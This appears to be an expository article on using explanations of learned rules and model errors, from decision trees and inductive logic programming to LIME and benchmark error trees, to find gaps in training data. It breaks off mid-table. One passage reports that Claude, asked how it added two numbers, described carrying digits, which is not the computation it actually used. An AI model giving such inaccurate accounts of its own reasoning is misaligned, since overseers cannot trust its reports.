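# Using explanations of learned rules to find gaps in knowledge and guide further training examples

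## What a learned rule is and how an error can show what it lacks

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following instructions that someone wrote out. Training produces a model, and every model makes some errors. Developers usually respond by collecting more examples and training again. They can instead obtain a readable account of why the model went wrong, use it to work out what the model lacks, and supply that one thing, which may be an example, a property that nobody recorded, a rule or a correct label. More data might have fixed the error anyway, so the diagnosis has to be useful enough to justify the extra work.

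The idea goes back to expert systems, early AI programs that reasoned with rules drawn from human specialists. Quinlan (1986) estimated in *Induction of Decision Trees* that interviewing a specialist yields a few rules per working day, while a complex task might need thousands. Partly because interviews were so slow, researchers turned to programs that learn rules from examples. These programs still produced rules that a person could read to see why a case had gone wrong.

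### Examples, attributes and rules

A *training example* is a single case together with its right answer, the *label*. An *attribute* is a property recorded for every case, and a learner can use only these attributes. In Quinlan's illustration, the examples are fourteen Saturday mornings, each described by four attributes (outlook, temperature, humidity, and whether it is windy) and labeled by whether it suits some unspecified activity. His program ID3 uses these examples to build a decision tree, a sequence of questions about the attributes that ends in a predicted label. Each path through the tree amounts to a *learned rule*, an if-then statement that a program has induced from examples, such as "if the outlook is sunny and the humidity is high, the morning is unsuitable." The term also covers a readable statement that only approximates what a trained model does, which matters for models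 that contain no rules.

An *explanation* is a readable account of why a model gave a particular output. Explaining a rule set's output takes almost no extra work, because the explanation is the rule that fired and the conditions the case met. When the model fails to reach a conclusion, the explanation is the condition the case did not meet.

*Background knowledge* means the facts, definitions and rules that people give a learner in addition to its training examples. A *gap* is anything missing from the model that caused an error.

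### Rule learning as a problem in logic

Inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that induces rules written in logic, has an exact statement of the task. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, start from three sets: background knowledge B, positive examples E+ (statements that are true of the thing to be learned) and negative examples E− (statements that are false of it). The program searches a space of possible rule sets for a hypothesis H that meets two conditions:

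- for every e in E+, B ∪ H ⊨ e (H is *complete*)
- for every e in E−, B ∪ H ⊭ e (H is *consistent*)

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so e must be true whenever everything in B and H is true. Most systems also make the closed world assumption, which treats anything they cannot prove as false.

Cropper and Dumančić's example has four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The background knowledge, B, states that Alice and Bob are Lego builders, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. The rule "happy if a Lego builder" entails that Bob is happy, which is false, so the rule is inconsistent. "Happy if an estate agent who enjoys Lego" does not entail that Alice is happy, so it is incomplete. "Happy if a Lego builder who enjoys Lego" is both consistent and complete.

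Each condition corresponds to a kind of error. An *incorrect answer* is a false conclusion that follows from the rules, which means they are too general somewhere. A *missing answer* is a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the rules, which means they are too narrow or too few. A person can therefore tell from the kind of error whether to narrow the rules or to broaden or add to them, even before reading them closely.

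*Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton and De Raedt, 1994), an older statement of the setting, also requires that B alone not entail the positive examples, so that H has something to add. In its family example, B contains the rule that a grandfather is the father of a parent, along with the facts that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, but it does not define a parent. Given that Henry is the grandfather of John and Alice, a program can induce the rule "X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y", which together with B entails both examples. The learned rule fills a gap in the background knowledge. It is still incomplete because fathers are parents too, but only an error on a later example would reveal this.

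Real training examples contain mistakes, and a rule set that is both complete and consistent may not exist. Most systems therefore relax these requirements. By default, Aleph, a widely used system, scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

### An invented example: which animals fly

The following invented case is small enough to check by hand. A learner has four training examples with two attributes each, and is later given a bat and a penguin.

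| Animal | Wings | Feathers | Flies | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes | yes | training |
| Eagle | yes | yes | yes | training |
| Dog | no | no | no | training |
| Cat | no | no | no | training |
| Bat | yes | no | yes | later |
| Penguin | yes | yes | no | later |

The rules "flies if it has feathers" and "flies if it has wings" are both complete and consistent on the training examples, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Suppose the learner chooses the feathers rule.

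The rule does not classify a bat as a flier. The explanation is that the rule requires feathers and a bat has none. A person who reads this can see that flight does not require feathers and that the training set contained no featherless flier. Adding this one example to E+ makes the feathers rule incomplete, while the wings rule still satisfies both conditions, so retraining produces "flies if it has wings".

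The repaired rule gives an incorrect answer for the penguin because the penguin has wings. Adding the penguin to E− cannot fix this, because the penguin and the sparrow have the same description, "wings, feathers". Two yes/no attributes allow four descriptions, and a rule gives one answer for each. That makes sixteen possible rules, all of which treat sparrows and penguins alike. Quinlan calls attributes "inadequate" for a training set when examples with identical descriptions need different answers.

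More examples of the same kind can even do harm. Suppose the learner uses Aleph's score and can use negation in its rules, and someone adds a penguin, an ostrich and an emu as negative examples. The wings rule now covers three fliers and three non-fliers, so it scores 0. The rule "flies if it has wings and no feathers" covers only the bat and scores 1. The learner switches to this second rule, which gets all three flightless birds right but wrongly classifies sparrows and eagles as flightless. Cases that a model got right before a repair and gets wrong after it are called *regressions*.

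Handling the penguin correctly requires a new attribute. Cropper and Dumančić give a similar example, in which three named birds fly and a fourth, a penguin, does not. Their background knowledge includes the relation "penguin", so a system that can use negation learns "flies if it is a bird and not a penguin". Adding that attribute would also fix the invented example, but the rule would then fail on an ostrich. Wing area relative to body weight would probably work for more birds. The explanation shows that some attribute is missing, but choosing a good one still takes someone who knows about birds.

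*A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) names both situations. The bat is a *boundary error*, which means that the model gets the case right if it is retrained with the correctly labelled case in the training set. The penguin is a *representation error*, which means that no rule the learner could produce fits the training set, here because of what Meek calls feature blindness. A program can test for a boundary error without human help, but it cannot in general distinguish a missing attribute from a wrong label. If two cases look identical but have opposite labels, they may differ in some way that nobody recorded, or one of them may be mislabelled. Meek leaves that judgement to the person teaching the system.

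### The cycle of repair

Both repairs follow the same five steps.

1. Explain the error. The rule "flies if it has wings" fired on a penguin.
2. Decide what is missing. The penguin and the sparrow have the same description, and the labels are right, so the gap is an attribute.
3. Supply it. Someone records wing area relative to body weight for every animal, old and new.
4. Retrain the model, or edit the rule by hand.
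5. Test. The penguin should now come out right, the sparrow, eagle, bat, dog and cat should still come out right, and so should an ostrich that took no part in the repair.

The ostrich matters because a model can get the penguin right just by memorizing it. For the bat, steps 1 and 2 are quick and step 3 takes one example. For the penguin, nearly all the value comes from step 2, because a wrong decision there leads people to collect examples of flightless birds.

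Researchers who repair text classifiers use a similar loop. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) divides it into three steps: show people explanations, collect their feedback, and update the model. The paper's example is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues on a program that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The training posts contained words that correlated with a topic in that collection but had nothing to do with it. Crowd workers looked at ten predictions, each with a score for how much every word had counted, and marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained. The classifier did better on new text after each of three rounds.

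### Adding data without a diagnosis

ID3 includes one of the simpler alternatives to this cycle. It builds a tree from a random subset of the training examples, which Quinlan calls the window, then tests the tree on the rest. If the tree gets some wrong, ID3 adds a selection of these to the window and builds a new tree. No one has to examine why a case failed. Quinlan reports that this produced correct trees after only a few iterations on training sets of up to 30,000 objects with up to 50 attributes. If those objects included a bat, it would eventually enter the window and the feathers rule would disappear. The procedure would fail if they included a penguin, because no correct tree would exist.

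*Active learning* is more selective. The program chooses which cases from an unlabelled pool a person should label. The simplest method is to pick the case about which the current model is least certain. For a yes/no question, that is the case with a predicted probability nearest one half. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) compares classifiers that sort documents about baseball from documents about hockey. After 30 new labels, a classifier that chose its own cases reached an accuracy of 0.810, against 0.730 for one given random cases. Each newly labelled case joins the training set, but the person neither gives a reason for the label nor receives one from the program.

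How far this gets without explanations depends on the gap. One version that Settles describes keeps a committee of models trained on the same labelled data and requests labels for the cases on which they disagree most. In the invented example, the committee could hold the feathers rule and the wings rule. These disagree about the bat, so the program would request a label for it before making an error on it, which is better than waiting for a mistake to explain. But any rule that fits the sparrow also predicts that the penguin flies, so the models agree about the penguin and the program has no reason to request a label. If someone labels a penguin anyway, the label doesn't help the learner. Settles notes that part of a model's error can come from an inadequate description of the cases, which the learner can do nothing about.

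Confident errors are a problem for active learning even when the data include the attributes needed to classify correctly. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may rely on colour alone, although the data also record whiskers and nose shape. If it does, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. A method that looks for low confidence will miss that picture, but a person who reads the rule "white means cat" will immediately think of white dogs.

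Several researchers have combined the two approaches. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) calls the ordinary exchange "completely opaque" to the person labeling, and describes a variant that shows the model's prediction and an explanation with each query. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that learns readable rules approximating how a model makes its confident predictions. The method then presents these rules to crowd workers as a challenge, to find confident predictions that are wrong.

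### When the model contains no rules

In a rule set, the text that explains an answer is also the mechanism that produces it, so changing the rule changes the answer. A large neural network, the kind of model behind today's language systems, consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and none of them is a statement about wings or whiskers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such a model learns, but not what it learns. Someone therefore has to construct the explanation afterwards, using a separate procedure that can produce a wrong one.

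Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path of computation approximates the sum while another works out the last digit. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that, in general, a self-explanation comes from a further computation that starts from the finished answer and may not involve whatever produced that answer. Training the model on more examples of carrying to fix an addition error would therefore target a procedure it does not use. For a neural network, then, the first step of the cycle yields a guess about the cause of an error, and that guess needs to be tested before anyone builds training data on it.

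## Tracing an error through readable rules

Even when a model consists of readable rules, finding the faulty one can take work. In most rule sets, one rule's conclusion is a condition in another, so a false conclusion may come from a bad rule several steps earlier.

Pazzani and Brunk (1990), in *Detecting and Correcting Errors in Rule-Based Expert Systems*, worked with chains short enough to follow by hand. Their expert system decides whether a student has to make payments on an educational loan. An undergraduate who worked as a loan processor wrote the rules, and Pazzani and Brunk planted four errors in them. With the errors in place, the rules include these:

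- No payment is due if the student is continuously enrolled.
- No payment is due if the student is eligible for a deferment.
- A student is continuously enrolled if enrolled in more than five units.
- A student is eligible for a deferment if eligible for a military, Peace Corps, financial, student or disability deferment.
- A student is eligible for a financial deferment if enrolled at the University of California, Irvine (UCI).
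- A student is eligible for a disability deferment if disabled and bankrupt.

### Following an incorrect answer down its proof

One student in the collection is taking ten units at UCI after a twelve-month absence. This student owes a payment, but the rules lead to the false conclusion that none is due. To find the fault, a person starts at that conclusion and checks whether each conclusion below it is true.

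1. "No payment is due" is false. It rests on "eligible for a deferment".
2. "Eligible for a deferment" is false. It rests on "eligible for a financial deferment".
3. "Eligible for a financial deferment" is false. It rests on "enrolled at UCI".
4. "Enrolled at UCI" is true.

If a rule's conditions are true and its conclusion is false, the rule is wrong, whatever the other rules contain. In this case, the wrong rule is the UCI rule, one of the planted errors. The two rules above it are sound but were applied to a false premise.

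Tracing a false conclusion back through its proof always leads to a faulty rule. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes the proof as a tree in which each conclusion sits above the ones it depends on. If everything directly beneath a false conclusion is true, the rule that produced it is at fault. Otherwise, the search continues from a false conclusion beneath it. The tree is finite, so the search has to stop.

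Tracing finds one fault at a time, though. Deleting the UCI rule does not correct this student's answer, because the student's ten units also satisfy the rule for being "continuously enrolled", which leads to the same false conclusion. The enrollment rule originally required that the student had never left school, but Pazzani and Brunk had removed that condition. The rules gave incorrect answers for 13 of the 24 students who owed a payment, and all 13 errors follow from the weakened enrollment rule. Deleting the UCI rule alone would therefore have been a correct repair, but it would have fixed none of these errors, so anyone judging repairs only by the number of errors would have rejected it.

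### Finding what blocked a missing answer

A different student is disabled, takes five units and has been away for at most three months. No payment is due, but this can't be derived from the rules. There is no proof to trace, so a person looks at the conditions that failed and asks whether each should have held.

"Continuously enrolled" failed correctly, because the student has five units and the rule requires more than five. "Eligible for a deferment" failed but should have held. Of the five kinds of deferment, only the disability deferment should have held, and its one rule requires both disability and bankruptcy. The bankruptcy condition failed correctly, because the student is not bankrupt. The basic facts are all correct, so the definition of a disability deferment must be too narrow.

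This diagnosis is less exact than the one for the UCI rule. Caballero and colleagues explain that a missing answer can be traced to a concept and all of its rules, whereas an incorrect answer can be traced to a single rule. Either dropping the bankruptcy condition or adding a second rule for disabled students who are not bankrupt would produce the missing answer.

### Shapiro's debugger and the number of questions

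Ehud Shapiro turned this kind of search into a procedure in 1982 and called it algorithmic debugging. He designed it for Prolog, a programming language whose programs are sets of logical rules. The debugger repeats the faulty computation, builds the tree, and repeatedly asks the user, "Did you expect this computation to produce this result?" The user has to know what is true but doesn't have to read the program. If the user answers yes, the debugger discards that result and everything beneath it, and if the user answers no, it keeps only that part of the tree.

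The number of questions depends on the order in which the debugger asks them. Shapiro's simpler strategy, *single stepping*, starts with the results that depend on no others and works upward, so it may ask about nearly every step. His *divide-and-query* strategy picks a result with about half of the remaining tree beneath it, so either answer removes about half, and the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a computation of 1,000 steps, single stepping could take almost 1,000 questions, while divide-and-query would take ten if each question halved the tree exactly, though real trees do not always divide so evenly.

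Ten questions can still be a burden if each is about an obscure intermediate result, and some later debuggers let the user reply "don't know". Caballero and colleagues conclude that, despite many attempts to build mature tools, the technique has not yet moved from universities into industry.

*An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* presents the Model Inference System, a learning program that Shapiro also built around this search. The system revises a set of rules as it receives facts, starting from a contradiction, which entails everything. When the rules entail something false, the system traces the proof to a false rule and removes it. When they fail to entail something true, it adds a narrower version of a rule it has already removed. Shapiro proved that for a broad family of problems the system identifies the right theory "in the limit", meaning that after finitely many facts it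 reaches a correct set of rules and stops changing it.

The guarantee depends on a very well-informed user. Richards and Mooney (1995), in *Automated Refinement of First-Order Horn-Clause Domain Theories*, point out that the Model Inference System needs a user who can say whether any statement about any concept in the rules is true. Shapiro's debugging system, PDS6, also relied on the user to decide which rule to change and to write any missing rules.

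### From the kind of error to the direction of repair

Pazzani and Brunk list four ways in which a rule base can be wrong, and each of them calls for its own repair.

| Fault | Effect on the rules | Error it causes | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule has an extra condition | too narrow | missing answer | drop the condition |
| A rule is absent | too narrow | missing answer | add a rule |
| A rule lacks a condition | too broad | incorrect answer | add the condition |
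| There is an extra rule | too broad | incorrect answer | delete the rule |

Logicians call narrowing a rule set *specializing* it and broadening it *generalizing* it. Adding a condition to a rule can only remove conclusions, and adding a rule can only create them, so new rules can't get rid of an incorrect answer. This doesn't hold if rules can contain negation. For example, with the rule "flies if it has wings and is not a penguin", broadening the definition of a penguin narrows the definition of a flier. Richards and Mooney left negation out of their system for this reason.

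Even when the direction of a change is known, someone must still decide where to make it. TEIRESIAS, a tool from the 1970s, showed experts the chain of reasoning but left them to decide which rule was wrong. Pazzani and Brunk's program KR-FOCL automates part of that task. It relearns the loan decision from data on 48 students, using the existing rules where they help, and records which conditions it had to add and which rules it never used. It then turns this record into questions for an expert.

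For the enrollment error, KR-FOCL had the user choose whether "never left school" belonged in the definition of "enrolled in more than five units" or in that of "continuously enrolled". Both changes classify all 48 students correctly, but only the second makes sense. For the missing rule about unemployed students, the program suggested making unemployment a direct reason for owing nothing, then a ground for a disability deferment, and finally a ground for a financial deferment. The user accepted only the last. The examples could not distinguish these options, which differ in what the intermediate concepts mean but not in who has to pay. Pazzani and Brunk tried the program only on small rule bases with a few errors, and it did not show the user which students had prompted a suggestion.

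### FORTE: replacing the user with examples

*Theory revision* is the use of examples to correct an existing set of rules. Richards and Mooney's system FORTE does this without asking anyone anything. It tests the rules on the training examples and marks every place where a change might help. Each rule that took part in proving a negative example is a candidate for narrowing. For a positive example that the rules cannot prove, FORTE marks the condition that failed, along with any earlier condition that may have caused the failure by supplying a wrong value. Richards and Mooney illustrate this with two rules about families:

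- A is a sister of B if A is a daughter of C and C is a parent of C.
- A is a daughter of B if A is female and B is a parent of A.

The first rule mistakenly requires C to be C's own parent instead of a parent of B. FORTE marks "C is a parent of C", the condition that fails. It also marks "A is a daughter of C", which supplied the value of C, and the parent condition inside the daughter rule, where that value came from. It does not mark the gender condition, which supplied no value. With three of the four conditions marked, this one example narrows the search only a little, but FORTE adds up the marks from the whole training set.

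The count gives each place a *potential*, the largest number of errors that a change there could fix. If a rule helped to prove five negative examples, narrowing it can fix at most five. FORTE works through the places from the highest potential down, trying edits such as deleting a rule or adding several conditions at once, and scores each edit on all the training examples. It stops searching when no edit at the remaining places could beat the best one so far, makes that edit, and starts again. Since it accepts only edits that raise accuracy, it can get stuck where no single edit helps. It got stuck this way nine times in more than 1,300 test runs.

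Richards and Mooney tested FORTE on twelve relationships, such as aunt and nephew, in a family of 86 people. They randomly damaged a correct set of 15 rules to produce five versions with an average of 3.6 errors and an accuracy of about 92%. At every training set size they tried, repairing these rules gave better results on unseen cases than learning new rules from the same examples. But when the rules had eight errors and the training set had 100 examples, FORTE did better starting from nothing. Since FORTE did the learning in both conditions, the comparison measures the value of starting with roughly correct rules but does not isolate the contribution of the trace.

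In a second test, FORTE repaired all 23 faulty Prolog programs that students had written for three exercises and believed to be correct. But it could also write all three programs from scratch using the same examples, and repair was no faster. Fixing a student's program for finding a path through a network took 87 seconds on average, while writing one took 24. The advantage of repair was that the corrected program kept most of the student's own approach.

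FORTE's main weakness is in recursive rules, which refer to themselves. For example, a rule for reversing a list may reverse the list without its first element and then put that element at the end. While FORTE is repairing such a rule, it cannot rely on the rule's output for shorter lists, so it looks up their reversals in the positive examples. To work on the reversal of [a,b,c], it needs examples that give the reversals of [b,c] and [c]. A set of examples that includes every such intermediate case is called *trace-complete*. If a case is missing, FORTE may not find the repair. FORTE is meant to reduce the number of examples needed, but users cannot be expected to know which cases the finished rule will need. Richards and Mooney therefore supplied every list of up to two elements from a three-letter alphabet, plus one list of three.

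### Hempel: finding the failing conditions automatically

Hempel, a rule learner from 2023, needs neither the user nor the trace-complete examples. It extends Popper, a system from 2021 that proposes a program (a set of rules), tests it, and uses the result to rule out others. If a program misses a positive example, Popper discards every narrower program, since those would miss it too. If a program entails a negative example, Popper discards every broader program. Popper detects only that a whole program failed, while Hempel identifies which part of it failed.

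The standard illustration is a program called droplast(A,B), which should be true when B is the list A without its last element. The positive examples are droplast([1,2,3],[1,2]) and droplast([1,2],[1]), and the negative example is droplast([1,2],[]). The background knowledge defines several conditions, including empty(A), which is true if A has no elements, and tail(A,B), which is true if B is A without its first element.

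Suppose the learner proposes this rule:

- droplast(A,B) ← empty(A), tail(A,B)

The rule misses both positive examples, so Popper rules out adding conditions to it. Hempel traces the attempted proof for [1,2], which stopped at empty(A) because [1,2] is not empty and never reached the tail condition. The shorter rule "droplast(A,B) ← empty(A)" must therefore fail as well, so Hempel can discard every one-rule program that requires A to be empty.

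An incorrect answer works in the opposite direction. Suppose the proposed program has two rules:

- droplast(A,B) ← tail(A,C), tail(C,B)
- droplast(A,B) ← tail(A,B)

The first rule removes two elements from the front. The tail of [1,2] is [2], and the tail of [2] is the empty list, so the program entails the negative example. This proof does not use the second rule. Popper discards programs that keep both rules and add more, while Hempel discards every program that contains the first rule.

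Finding the part of a program that fails excludes more programs than knowing only that the whole program fails, because more programs contain the part. Suppose there are ten possible conditions and a rule may have up to three. Nine rules contain both empty(A) and tail(A,B): the pair alone, and the pair with any one of the other eight conditions. But 46 rules contain empty(A), including one with no other condition, nine with one other and 36 with two others. Tracing the failure to empty(A) therefore raises the number of rules excluded by a single test from 9 to 46. Finding a failing part does not always help, because removing an entire rule from a program that misses an answer leaves a narrower program, which Popper would have discarded anyway.

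In a demonstration with seven candidate programs, h1 to h7, the difference looks like this:

| Test | Popper tries | Popper also rules out | Hempel tries | Hempel also rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 | h4 | h1 | h2, h4 |
| 2 | h2 | none | h3 | h5, h7 |
| 3 | h3 | h7 | h6 (correct) | |
| 4 | h5 | none | | |
| 5 | h6 (correct) | | | |

Hempel finds the failing part by recording which conditions Prolog reaches along each branch of the attempted proof. When an answer is missing, it must then run the shortened program again, because a program with fewer conditions might succeed by another route. Hempel assumes the definitions of empty and tail are correct, so it needs no human answers. Shapiro's debugger did not assume this, so it had to ask a person about intermediate results.

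### Whether the trace saved time

Hempel's developers compared it with Popper under identical settings, so the trace was the only difference. This is an unusually well-controlled test of whether an explanation is worth computing, although it measures search speed rather than the quality of the examples.

Hempel tried fewer programs than Popper on all 13 list-processing problems, which were each run 20 times with ten positive and ten negative examples. It tried fewer than half as many on seven problems and was slower on only one. In one run of a problem called dropk, Popper tried 851 programs that contained the same hopeless fragment, while Hempel tried 48. Both systems reached 100% accuracy on the same ten problems, so the trace mostly affected how long learning took.

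The developers also used 312 text-reformatting tasks, each with five training examples and five separate test examples. Hempel tried fewer programs than the other system on all 54 tasks where at least one of the two exceeded 90% accuracy, and it took less time on 51 of them.

Tracing helped less when it found little new or took a long time. On a problem about lists of even numbers, Hempel tried 354 programs before it isolated a failing part that it had not already tested as a program. On the easiest of four problems about classifying toy trains, tracing 800 examples took more time than it saved. Aleph, the older rule learner, outperformed Hempel on all four train problems, so a different search method can matter more than explaining failures.

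Later systems identify the causes of failure more precisely. Hempel sometimes attributes a failure to a fragment that includes an irrelevant condition alongside "C is odd" and "C is even", although those two alone make the rule impossible to satisfy. Cropper and Hocquette (2024), in *Learning Logic Programs by Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Subprograms*, isolate the smallest combination that can never be true, and report reductions in learning time of up to 99%. Cropper and Cerna (2025), in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, look for unnecessary conditions. Their system, REDUCER, learned faster than Popper on 96 of 449 tasks and slower on 4, with no significant difference on the rest. Where it was faster, it saved 28 minutes on average, and the checks took about 2% of its learning time.

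A person could also find gaps in the training data by looking at one kind of condition that REDUCER rejects. Suppose a rule requires a number to be odd and less than 10, and the negative examples are 1, 2 and 3. The limit of 10 excludes none of them, so REDUCER treats it as pointless. But the limit may be correct, and the training set may lack a negative example above 10. REDUCER cannot distinguish a pointless limit from a missing example, but a person who sees the rejected condition could supply an example that does.

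Language models can now propose the rules. In ALBI, a system by Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), a language model writes candidate rules and Prolog tests them. If the best candidate fails, ALBI sends the model some of the examples that the candidate got wrong and reports whether it was too general or too specific. With each of three language models, ALBI solved all 30 benchmark tasks in an average of 1.4 to 1.7 rounds. Popper also solved all 30, averaging about 82 seconds per task, compared with 334 seconds for the fastest version of ALBI.

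About 40% of the tasks needed more than one round, and Benterki and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedback is essential. This result shows that first attempts often failed. To show that the diagnosis helped, they would have to compare it with asking the model to try again without one.

ALBI also shows how much a trace depends on having an error to start from. One task, about analyzing computer programs, had no negative examples. A language model wrote a correct set of rules, then damaged one of them when asked to shorten the set. The damaged version passed every test because there were no negative examples to expose the error.

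### Concepts that the rules cannot express

Even a perfect trace can only point to rules and conditions that exist. For the penguin, the trace ends at "flies if it has wings" and doesn't include wing area, because no rule or record mentions it. The same limit appears in software verification, where programs check other programs against a specification. The method in *Why does it fail?* (2026) explains a failed check by unfolding the definitions of the terms involved, so it cannot explain a term that has no definition.

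FORTE can combine the concepts it has but cannot invent new ones, as a test on a model of the Space Shuttle's thruster system shows. Richards and Mooney gave FORTE a correct model of the system, along with the behavior that a leaking fuel pipe would cause. FORTE found the right place to revise, and deleted only the constraint that the fuel leaving the tank equals the fuel gained by the pipes beyond it. An engineer who sees the deletion can infer that fuel is escaping, but the revised model does not represent a leak.

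A language model can sometimes use concepts it was not given. On one ALBI task about arrangements of game pieces, the model checked whether two things were different, although that test was not on its list of permitted conditions. It solved the task with two rules in four rounds, while Popper, which did not have the test, took 26. Prolog can always make that check, but it cannot work out a penguin's wing area from a record that says only "wings, feathers", so someone would still have to measure it.

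## Finding the reason when the model has no readable rules

People who want to explain a neural network's errors have to work from its behavior, because it has no proof to trace back and no failed condition to look up. They can observe which inputs it gets wrong and how its output changes when the input changes. From this, they can estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a single output, or describe what many failed cases have in common.

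Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a trade-off in how much of a model's behavior to explain at once. Reading explanations one output at a time takes a lot of effort, while an explanation of the whole model tends to miss the less obvious faults. Explaining a group of errors falls between the two. In 2021 they knew of no study that had debugged a text model this way, but researchers have since built several tools that describe groups of errors.

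### Explaining one output with a simpler model

*Feature attribution* gives each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of an image, a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which gets these scores from a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the real one in the neighborhood of a single input. For a text, LIME works as follows:

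1. Make many copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the real model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a surrogate that adds up a base value and a score for each word present, choosing the scores that minimize Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

Here f(z) is the real model's output on copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's output, and π(z) is the weight. LIME also limits how many words get a score, often to ten, so that a person can read the result.

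Suppose a classifier sorts posts from two newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, and gives a Christian post a 0.90 probability of being about atheism. To keep the arithmetic short in this invented example, we delete only the words "posting" and "prayer" and halve the weight for each deleted word.

| Words kept | Model's probability of atheism | Weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
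| posting, prayer | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |
| posting | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| prayer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| neither | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The word "posting" adds 0.60 to the probability when "prayer" is present and 0.48 when it is absent. The first difference has twice the weight of the second, so the score for "posting" is 0.56. The same calculation gives "prayer" a score of −0.10. The model's mistake therefore comes mostly from "posting", a word that has nothing to do with religion.

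Ribeiro and colleagues found this fault in the newsgroup classifier that their crowd workers later repaired. It correctly classified 94% of the newsgroup posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version from which the researchers had removed many such words scored 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites. Adding more posts from the same newsgroups would have added more of the same misleading words.

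Attribution can also help with missing answers, although there is at first no output to explain. In *Explain to Fix*, Gudovskiy, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2018) studied a program that finds objects in photographs. When it missed an object, they lowered the confidence required for a detection, for example from 50% to 1%, and explained the low-confidence detection that best matched the object. In one photograph, the program detected a bus with only 48% confidence, and the attribution scores showed that a car in front of the bus counted against the detection. They suggested finding or generating training images to fill such gaps, but did not test this.

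### How far to trust the scores

Attribution methods can disagree about the same output. SHAP, a method related to LIME, is based on Shapley values, which average the change a word makes over every order in which the words could be added. In the newsgroup example, these values are 0.54 for "posting" and −0.12 for "prayer", close to LIME's scores. The differences can be much larger on real images. Gudovskiy and colleagues compared methods on 36 detections. Their own scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with LIME's, while those of an older method that covers up parts of the image had a correlation of only about 0.2. LIME's scores also depend on which copies it randomly samples, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty.

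To check LIME against a known answer, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and other readable classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but we can't run the same check on a large neural network because we don't know which features it used.

A surrogate can also fail because its features can't express the model's reason. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by showing and hiding patches, and no patch represents the tone of the whole picture, just as no attribute distinguished the penguin from the sparrow. A surrogate that simply adds up word scores may also fit poorly if the model responds to combinations of words. Users can detect a poor fit by comparing the surrogate's outputs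 with the model's. In the newsgroup example, the largest difference is about 0.05.

### Describing a pattern across many errors

An explanation of one error does not show whether the error is typical. To find out, developers can run a model on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and look for the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Language models now do much of the reading this requires. TextDiff gives a language model a sample of questions that the tested model failed and solved, and asks it to describe the weaknesses that separate the two groups. QualEval has a language model list perhaps 20 capabilities, assigns each question to them, and identifies the capabilities with the lowest scores. Because the list fixes the level of detail in advance, a capability may be too broad to guide a repair.

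*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the capabilities in a tree instead. A language model describes the skill each question requires. EvalTree groups questions with similar descriptions, keeps splitting the groups until each holds a single question, and has the language model name the groups from the bottom up. On a mathematics benchmark, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyze shapes.

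EvalTree then searches from the top for groups whose accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold. If a model does badly at abstract algebra but well at basic arithmetic, EvalTree reports "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra".

Nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues invented some to test EvalTree. They chose ten weaknesses for each of two benchmarks and generated artificial results that were worse on the matching questions. EvalTree recovered the invented weaknesses more accurately than TextDiff or QualEval for most list lengths.

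EvalTree groups questions by what they are about, which may not match the reason for the errors. For example, it may group questions about triangles together even if the model fails only those that need a long calculation. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's results to choose the groups. It grows a decision tree, as Quinlan's ID3 does, but a language model generates the attributes.

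At each step, the language model reads a group of questions with their correct answers and proposes ten ways to divide the group, for example by topic, number of reasoning steps or form of the answer. It does not see which questions the tested models got wrong. It then sorts the questions under each proposal, and TIDE calculates which division best separates success from failure.

For a single model, that calculation uses the variance of the results, which is p(1 − p) if the model gets a share p of the questions right. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, so that p is 0.7 and the variance is 0.21. Two proposals divide the questions into halves:

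| Proposed division | Accuracy in each half | Average variance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| short or long calculation | 95% and 45% | 0.1475 | 0.0625 |
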